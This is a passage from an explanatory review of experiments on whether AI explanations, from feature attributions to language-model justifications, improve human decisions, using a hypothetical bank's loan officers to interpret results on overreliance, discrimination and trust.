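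| Value of the explanation | What it measures | In this bank |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The most that anyone could gain by using the information in each file | 85 − 60 = 25 points |
| Human-complementary | How much of that gain the officers' decisions don't already capture | 85 − 78 = 7 points |
| Behavioural | How much the explanation actually improved their decisions | 80 − 78 = 2 points |

(For the middle row, Guo and colleagues use the score an ideal reasoner could reach by seeing only the officers' decisions. Here that is also 78%, provided the reasoner could do no better than copy them.)

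A gain of two points is small compared with 25 but more respectable compared with seven. If the middle figure, seven, had been close to zero, the bank could have skipped the study. The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the decision and the information available. A researcher with enough past cases with known outcomes can therefore calculate it before designing any explanation.

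Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and not ordering one scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could score while ignoring the patient's details. LIME, SHAP and similar past cases each provided only a small part of this value alone, so a doctor would still have to study the patient's records.

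#### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation *z* is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs *x* and the model's prediction *ŷ*.

1. A program computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so anyone who has *x* and *ŷ* could in principle work out *z*.
2. An ideal reasoner with only *x* and *ŷ* can therefore do at least as well as one who also has *z*, by working out *z* first and then making the same decision.
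3. An ideal reasoner who has *z* can always ignore it, and so does at least as well as one without it.
4. Each does at least as well as the other, so their expected scores are equal.

The published proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information can't make it more valuable to an ideal user. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs doesn't even need its prediction.

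Explanations may still help people despite this result. Guo and colleagues describe two ways real decision-makers fall short of the ideal. Some take in the facts imperfectly. For example, an officer might skim a forty-page file and miss the debts, and an attribution that lists the debts first would make up for the oversight. Others judge the chances correctly but still choose the wrong action.

The proof also assumes that the person has the model's inputs. A refused applicant usually hasn't seen her file, so if an explanation gives the income on record, she can learn something she couldn't have worked out. Officers may also have information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as an applicant's new job. The researcher can test for this by checking whether adding the officers' own decisions to those inputs raises the ideal reasoner's score.

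The proof is most useful for challenging designers to justify their explanations. If an explanation contains nothing new for someone who has the file, its designer should be able to say which human limitation it compensates for and test whether it does so.

#### When random highlights help

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from the hotel-review task, which Lai and Tan published in 2019. Heatmaps highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing people similar reviews raised it by 8, and heatmaps highlighting random words raised it by 7.

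Random highlights can't show anyone whether a review is genuine. A likely reason for the gain is that the highlights made the AI look more convincing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the original results and reports that people accepted the AI's answers more often with random highlights than with no explanation, and more often still with real ones. The AI was right far more often than people were, so almost anything that persuaded them to follow it would have improved their accuracy. The real highlights may also have helped in other ways, but the margins of error are too wide to show that they did better than the random ones.

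When people judged the tone of book and beer reviews, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The method would have predicted this, because nearly all of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect.

The approach requires a correct answer and an agreed score, so it suits an officer's decision better than an applicant's wish to know whether the bank treated her fairly. For images or long texts, the ideal reasoner's score is only an estimate, because researchers have to group similar cases to calculate it.

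### Misplaced reliance or poor discrimination

Guo and colleagues' 2024 paper separates how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it from which of its answers they follow. This distinction resolves a contradiction in how researchers talk about reliance. In several studies, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, yet most of the errors came from overreliance.

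Suppose an officer and a model disagree on 100 applications. The model is right on 60 and the officer on the other 40, and a careful reader of the files could tell which are which. The officer follows the model on 70 applications, of which the model is right on 45 and wrong on 25. The officer rejects the model's answer on the other 30 and is right on 15 of them, so 60 of the 100 final decisions are correct.

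A perfect judge would have made 100 correct decisions, or 90 if required to follow the model exactly 70 times, because that would mean accepting ten of its wrong answers as well as all 60 of its right ones. Of the officer's 40 wrong decisions, ten came from following the model too often (reliance loss) and 30 from following it on the wrong applications (discrimination loss). The officer would also have made 60 correct decisions by following the model every time.

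The researchers applied this to an LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), who had suggested that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, but telling them where it tends to fail might have helped.

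### Design choices that decide the result

The same explanation can look helpful in one study and harmful in another because the studies are set up differently, for example with different comparison groups. As in tests of understanding, researchers need a group that sees only the AI's predictions to isolate what the explanation adds. The hotel review study is a reason to add another group that sees a meaningless explanation. A group working without AI is still useful because it shows whether the AI helped at all.

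The AI's accuracy on the chosen cases matters at least as much. In the invented yes/no experiment, the AI was right half the time, and explanations lowered people's accuracy from 60% to 58%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the same explanations would have raised their accuracy from 68% to about 79%. At these rates, explanations raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 56% of the time. Neither result would mean that the explanations helped people spot errors. With the more accurate AI, people would have scored 90% by accepting every answer.

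Researchers often include many wrong answers to learn how people handle them. Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice on the LSAT questions equally often, and say that the resulting accuracy does not represent GPT-4o's. A bank could take the acceptance rates from such a study and recalculate accuracy for its own model's error rate, as above. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more reliable model, but they might well stop checking its advice.

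Payment affects how much thought people give to the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when being right is worth the effort. Bo and colleagues paid people $1.28 for a session that typically took about ten minutes, plus a bonus of up to 26 cents for correct answers. The bonus averaged 7 cents, so participants had much less at stake than a loan officer responsible for a bad loan. Because answers given before and after the advice could both earn a bonus, some people may also have hedged by giving two different answers. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or paid online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

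Finally, it matters whether people could check the answer themselves. Bo and colleagues wanted questions that people could reason about but not look up, so they reworded an LSAT question to keep search engines from finding it and asked people to estimate the number of chickpeas in a jar the researchers had photographed. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it rules out the checks that many professionals can make, such as an officer phoning an employer when they doubt the income on a form.

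If people can't check the AI's answers and its errors follow no pattern, no explanation will help them choose which answers to reject. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the best policy is then to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person, and never if it is less accurate. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information can prompt people to use what they know even if it doesn't verify the answer. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants doesn't show whether it is wrong about this one, but it gives the officer a good reason to phone.

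## Whether explanations improve decisions: the experimental record

If a bank adds explanations to the AI scores its loan officers already see, the officers will probably decide slightly better, though perhaps not by enough for the bank to notice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results of many experiments. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did much better than people who worked without AI, but only a little better than people who saw the answer alone.

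Haag measured each difference in standard deviations, so that experiments on different tasks could go into one average:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

People given AI predictions with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). They outperformed people given only the predictions by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the invented bank's test of its loan explanation, scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so these differences would be about 6 points and 1 point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the predictions about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

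Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer. A software company that compares its "explainable" system with unaided staff can report a large gain even if the explanations contributed little.

### What the average covers

Haag searched three academic databases, followed citations in both directions, and kept 33 experiments. In all of them, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, each person took part in only one condition, and the explanation was available during the decision. The comparison with prediction-only support included about 7,700 people. The analysis gave more weight to more precise experiments and allowed the true effect to differ between experiments, since highlighted words in a hotel review may not help as much as SHAP values for a loan.

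To keep the results comparable, Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's answer. An explanation could therefore greatly improve officers' mental model of the system without affecting this average. Haag also excluded experiments that gave explanations only after a task, to help with the next one, so the average doesn't cover what people learn for later cases.

In some experiments, the comparison group got no explanations but saw the AI's confidence along with its prediction. A confidence score is a useful warning in itself, so explanations may look slightly less valuable in this average than they would compared with predictions alone.

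Haag then rated each experiment's risk of bias using a standard tool from medical research. Researchers often didn't report how they had assigned people to groups, or they dropped participants afterwards. The benefit over prediction-only support was 0.28 in experiments at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

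Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.09. That is plausible, but only four experiments were at high risk of bias. In the comparison with no support, the effect was larger in the better experiments (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37). That difference could be due to chance, or the tasks may have differed between the two groups.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier given almost the same estimates, based on only nine articles.

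| Effect of AI with explanations, in standard deviations | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no support | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Compared with prediction-only support | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Schemmer and colleagues reported no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's answer, whereas Haag reported a small one. The estimates barely differ, but Haag had far more participants and so a much narrower interval. The two analyses share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation, while Haag counted them as part of the baseline against which explanations were measured.

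Neither average is a good forecast for a particular bank. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. With a spread of 12 points, that range runs from 7 points worse to 9 points better.

### Does the form of the explanation matter?

Haag also compared three forms of explanation with prediction-only support. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), examples 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The differences among the three forms were not statistically significant, and Haag concludes that form alone doesn't systematically affect performance.

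The evidence is too weak to show that the three forms are equally good. The interval for counterfactuals includes both a harm and a benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation. Haag also grouped rules from Anchors with counterfactuals, because an anchor shows which changes would leave the prediction the same. A rule and a counterfactual give an officer very different information, so their combined average could hide a benefit from one and a harm from the other.

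In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, counterfactuals improved decisions and SHAP values did not, which is the reverse of the order in these averages. One experiment isn't enough to show which form of explanation is best for loans, but a bank that rejected counterfactuals because of Haag's average might be rejecting the form that suits its officers best.

### More trust, but in what?

Explanations have a clearer effect on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found 1,305 papers on the subject from 2017 to 2024 and analysed the 90 that met their criteria. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, so explainability accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

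Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust wouldn't show that explanations calibrate trust. Suppose a bank has two loan models, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Officers rate their trust in both at 4 out of 7, and explanations raise both ratings to 5. Trust has risen with explainability, but the officers still can't tell the good model from the bad one. Now suppose a better explanation reveals that the worse model relies on out-of-date incomes, and trust in it drops to 2. The officers' trust now matches the models' accuracy more closely, but this result would weaken the correlation.

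Atf and Lewis didn't analyse whether people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and most of the 90 studies they reviewed measured trust with questionnaires.

### The experiments that changed the debate

The evidence that explanations improve decisions looked stronger around 2020 than it does now. Several experiments had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its answers. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people, and that it would have done better alone than the people did with its help.

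| Task | People alone | People with AI and explanations | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Predicting who has a high income | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

When the AI is this much better than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often, as random highlights probably did with the hotel reviews. That gain is a poor argument for keeping a person involved, since the person is usually there to catch the AI's mistakes.

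Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their main study, online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 LSAT logic questions. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. For the reviews, workers earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they couldn't get it by copying the AI.

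Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw explanations as well. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer and, in some groups, those that supported the opposite answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, adapting some from a preparation book. Each group had about 100 people.

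People and the AI did better together than either did alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer scored 88%. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks.

The overall scores averaged two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When an AI is usually right, a small gain on its right answers can cancel out a much larger loss on its wrong ones. If it is right 84% of the time, for example, a gain of 1 point on its right answers offsets a loss of about 5 points on its wrong ones (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 ≈ 0).

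The study's results varied by task, though many later papers cite it as evidence that explanations make people follow an AI whether it is right or wrong. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its answer explained did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves, and so learned to rely on the AI less. Of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those doing the LSAT.

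The study also couldn't have detected a benefit as small as Haag's average. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.28 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09. The two results are therefore compatible. Bansal and colleagues showed that explanations don't bring the large gains many people had hoped for, and researchers needed thousands of participants to find a small gain.

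In the house-price study in the table, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) gave people predictions from regression models, some of which were simple enough to read. Seeing how a simple model worked did not help people catch its errors. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a glass-box model will let staff notice when it goes wrong. An unfaithful explanation can't account for the result, because people saw the model itself. An officer can understand a formula without knowing whether it suits an unusual case.

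### Tests with professionals

Most of these experiments used paid online workers, who have less knowledge to draw on than a doctor or a loan officer. Professionals might be better at noticing when an explanation makes no sense, but few studies have tested this.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) recruited eight people who score sleep recordings for a living for *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Several others declined because they feared that AI would take their jobs. The scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began, either from the start of scoring or after the scorer had marked the recording alone. It gave either suggestions only or suggestions with its confidence, its cut-off for reporting an arousal, and a chart of the signals that mattered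 most.

The headline result is that when scorers used the AI to check their finished work, the version with explanations improved performance by about 30% more than the version without. There are three reasons to be cautious about this figure:

- The explanations came together with confidence scores, so the study can't show which of the two helped.
- Each condition had its own patient recording. On the recording that scorers checked with explanations, the AI itself was more accurate, scoring 0.85 on a measure that emphasises finding every arousal, compared with 0.79 on the other.
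- The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the clinical annotations that had also trained the AI. Each recording's annotations came from a single expert, so scorers could improve on this measure by adopting that expert's habits.

The last point matters because sleep scorers often disagree, and in this study their agreement was only slightly better than chance. The researchers therefore also compared the scorers with a consensus built from everyone's unaided work. By this standard, checking with the AI made no difference on average, with or without explanations. Performance was 0.57 before and after, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After checking, the scorers found about 13 more of the 76 arousals in the consensus, but they also marked about 34 more events that weren't in it. They added many of the AI's suggestions and almost never deleted a mark of their own.

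The consensus is itself biased, because the scorers' unaided answers helped define what counted as correct. But this bias doesn't readily explain why scorers added more events when the AI's suggestions came with explanations and confidence scores. That increase would be expected if the extra information was persuasive. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

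Kraft and colleagues also cite several other studies of clinicians. Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists were more accurate when they saw which features of an image mattered than when they saw prototypes. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while experienced ones gained nothing significant. Beginners have more to gain from following a good AI, so they may have improved more because they were easier to persuade, even though experts should be better at spotting a bad explanation.

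Working with fraud analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues showed that conclusions about explanations can also change completely when the measure reflects the organisation's goals and the options its staff really have, such as passing a difficult case to a senior colleague. The experiments in Haag's average counted only right and wrong answers, so an explanation that led an officer to refer a doubtful application to someone else would not have counted as a benefit.

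### When the person judging the explanation is the person affected

An officer uses an explanation to make a decision, while an applicant has to decide how to respond to that decision, which in a legal case can mean deciding whether to appeal. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 10, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

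People's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 out of 7 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them.

Courts might welcome fewer appeals, but they benefit the people concerned only if the rulings are right. Someone with a strong case who decides not to appeal because of the explanation is worse off. The press release mentions no comparison of sound and mistaken rulings. Researchers could easily add one by giving half the participants a ruling with an error that the explanation makes visible, such as a wrong date, and seeing whether those people become more likely to appeal. If explanations reduced appeals equally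 in both halves, they would be pacifying people without helping them find mistakes.

The similar results for the two kinds of explanation give this worry some support. A general account of how the AI works gives a losing party almost no way to find an error in their own case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal nearly as much as an account of the recommendation did. Still, feeling respected by a court has some value even if it doesn't improve decisions, and people who drop a hopeless appeal save time and money.

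These participants only imagined a ruling, and evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through it.

### Why the gains are small, and when they might be larger

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations add so little. Haag favors the idea that many explanations don't fit the task. According to cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991, people solve problems better when information comes in a form that suits the mental work involved. A counterfactual might suit someone exploring how a system behaves but distract someone with ten seconds to classify a review. This would explain why no form of explanation was best on average.

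That finding only weakly supports the theory, because it would also be true if no form of explanation helped much on any task. Haag didn't measure how well each explanation fitted its task. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact, since anyone can say that a failed explanation must have been a poor fit. In a fair test, researchers would predict which form will suit which task, then try every form on every task.

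Another suggestion is that checking an explanation takes too much effort. If it takes as long as answering the question, the explanation saves no work. Bansal's study has some evidence for the suggestion. Participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and about a minute on each LSAT question. Among participants who said they had used the explanations, 17% of those judging reviews used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with only 2% of those answering LSAT questions.

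But effort can't fully explain when explanations help. People took about equally long on beer and book reviews, yet explaining the AI's answer made them worse at catching its mistakes on beer reviews and better on book reviews. A more likely reason is that people could recognise the AI's mistakes more easily on the book reviews. Making an explanation quicker to read won't help much if readers have no independent way of telling that the answer is wrong.

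The third suggestion, which Guo and colleagues' method can test, is that explanations add little useful information to what people already have. This fits Bansal's results. On each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers it was least confident about, so anyone who could see the confidence score already knew where to look for all but one of them. The low-confidence answers were still right 72% of the time, so people couldn't improve by rejecting them all. They needed help deciding which of the 25 to reject, and highlighted words apparently didn't provide it.

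The LSAT explanations had even less chance of doing so. The researcher wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, keeping the same tone and length whether the option was right or wrong. A careful reader might have found the flaw in a bad argument, but that was about as hard as answering the original question. Better-written explanations wouldn't necessarily have solved this. On the reviews, explanations from a human expert did no better than ones from LIME, although participants found the expert's more useful.

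A lack of information can explain why explanations don't help, but not why they sometimes do harm. People would have ignored explanations they recognized as uninformative. Instead, on beer reviews and the LSAT, they accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. Explanations must also persuade people to accept the AI's answer, even when it is wrong. This would also explain why explanations looked more useful in the earlier experiments, where the AI was much better than its users and accepting more of its answers would have improved their decisions.

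Skimming may make this worse. About three in ten people who used the highlights on reviews said they did so to read faster. A reader who stops at a highlighted sentence of praise can miss a complaint at the end of the review. Saving time is a benefit that studies of accuracy don't measure, but readers may save it by skipping the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

An explanation is most likely to improve decisions when it shows readers something that conflicts with what they know. Bansal and colleagues give an example from healthcare. A readable model of pneumonia had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, and doctors who saw this immediately suspected a problem because they knew that asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia. They were judging a global explanation of the model, not deciding about one patient, so the example doesn't show that local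 explanations would help doctors at the bedside. A loan officer might similarly notice that a model counts a recent job change against an applicant who has just moved to a safer, better-paid job. An online worker who saw the same explanation but not the new contract would have no reason to object.

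## Explanations written by language models

A language model usually includes reasons with its answer, even when nobody asks for them. A loan officer who types in an applicant's details might get "I would decline this application", followed by a paragraph about debts, income and job history. The officer can read this explanation without interpreting a chart or knowing what a SHAP value is. Because it looks like something a colleague would write, the officer may trust it as they would trust a colleague.

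LIME and SHAP run the model on other cases to estimate what affects its output, but a written explanation about debts may not involve any measurement of the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this kind of text describes why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. They suggest that models explain themselves so readily because developers tune them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer answers.

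### Traces, summaries and justifications

A reasoning trace is text that a model generates before its answer. A summary condenses the trace, and a justification comes after the answer and argues for it. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw traces, so their users see something closer to a summary.

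The trace is the most plausible description of how the model reached its answer, because a language model generates each word from the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer. But it may not do so in the way a reader would assume. A trace can leave out something that changed the answer, or include steps that made no difference. Palod and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who showed that models are not always faithful to their traces. They also cite recent studies that found only a loose correlation between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is.

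A summary inherits these faults and can add its own, especially if a different model writes it. A justification is the least likely to show how the model reached its answer, because it is produced by starting from the answer and generating support for it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is an example. While preparing an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 questions was right, and also why the wrong answer was right. ChatGPT produced a usable paragraph for all 24 answers.

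Readers can't easily tell whether a text describes how the model reached its answer. In Palod's experiment, DeepSeek R1 solved the problems and another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications afterwards, so the justifications could not have been a record of how R1 worked. People still rated 83% of them as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of R1's own traces.

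### Visual puzzles and logic questions

An unfaithful explanation might still help people decide whether an answer is right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on two kinds of problem in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and the results differed greatly between the two.

The first study used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which people choose which of eight pictures completes a pattern of shapes. In it, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Some explanations were text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others were heatmaps from a specialised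 puzzle-solving network. The 48.8% combines the two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of text.

A second study put 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. The AI answered six of the puzzles correctly. Students without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who read Claude's explanations replaced only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers with right ones, the lowest rate among the groups with AI. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option replaced 37.5%.

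The differences in recovery across the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), so this result is weaker evidence against text than it looks. Each group had 20 students who saw four wrong answers each, so the comparison is between 13 corrections out of 80 and 30 out of 80. The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, and Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Some of the gap may therefore come from the puzzles or from the kind of mistake each AI made.

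The third study used LSAT logic questions, with answers from ChatGPT-5. It had 80 students in four groups of 20. The AI was again right on about six questions out of ten.

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
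| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here ChatGPT's text helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Students who read it were the only group to do better than the AI alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The gain of 24 points over prediction-only support is far larger than the small average benefit Haag found for older forms of explanation, and far larger than anything in Bansal's bigger LSAT experiment, which supplied the expert explanations that Cohen and colleagues reused. A result this large from 20 people per group and ten questions needs repeating before anyone relies on its size. The evidence on recovery is also less certain than it appears, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, and one of them may be a copying error.

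Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem, whereas readers of the puzzle explanations had to translate words back into shapes. They acknowledge that the tasks also differed in the model used, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities. The instructions to the models are another possible reason. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences on each of the four options for the LSAT. If students saw all four explanations, they could compare the options instead of reading a case for one of them.

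### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues tested that kind of comparison. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them science and maths problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight of the AI's answers as correct or incorrect, and four of the eight were correct. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

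The researchers measured "false trust", the share of the answers people accepted that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

If someone accepts ten answers and four are wrong, their false trust is 40%. The last column of the table is the discrimination measure d′, calculated here from the two acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust | d′ |
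|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People who read the full trace made as many correct judgements as those who read arguments for and against, and their d′ was slightly higher. They also state that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but false trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

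Showing arguments for and against does seem to have a narrower advantage. People who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers, and were about as willing to accept answers overall as people who saw no explanation. The trace made people more willing to say "correct", which mostly helped them when the AI was right. A bank that loses much more from a bad loan than from a missed good one might therefore prefer the two-sided explanation.

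Even this is uncertain, because each condition produced only about 200 judgements. The 6.6-point gap between the two-sided arguments and the answer alone therefore has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and more if each person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

False trust is also a poor measure for comparing studies, because it depends on how often the AI is right. Someone who accepts every answer without judging any of them has a false trust of 50% with this AI, which is right half the time, and 10% with one that is right 90% of the time.

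The raw traces may have helped partly because some of them were bad, and a muddled trace seems to have been a useful warning. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. A summary that tidied up a muddled trace could remove the warning, though people reading summaries did only slightly worse than those reading raw traces, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

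Two-sided text doesn't fully correct overconfidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested a similar format for fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, with 16 people per condition. People's confidence in their wrong judgements averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both one-sided and two-sided explanations lowered this confidence compared with passages retrieved from a reference source, but they also lowered confidence in right judgements.

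### Wording, length and sources

Persuasive wording seems a likely cause of overreliance, so in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively the explanations were worded. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

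The researchers expected more persuasive text to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy didn't change significantly. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but only the neutral text produced a clear increase over the prediction alone. The extreme version may have put people off. In a later, exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. An explanation may therefore still persuade people after a developer removes the sales language.

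Longer explanations can also be more persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, they overestimated how often the models were right. Some of this overestimation may be due to an unusually hard set of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. They also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

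The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one more likely to be correct only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the text didn't convey to readers.

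Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would react to a system that always worded its answers this way.

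In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both, and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
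| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong and Theta's errors often matched people's own guesses. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it did.

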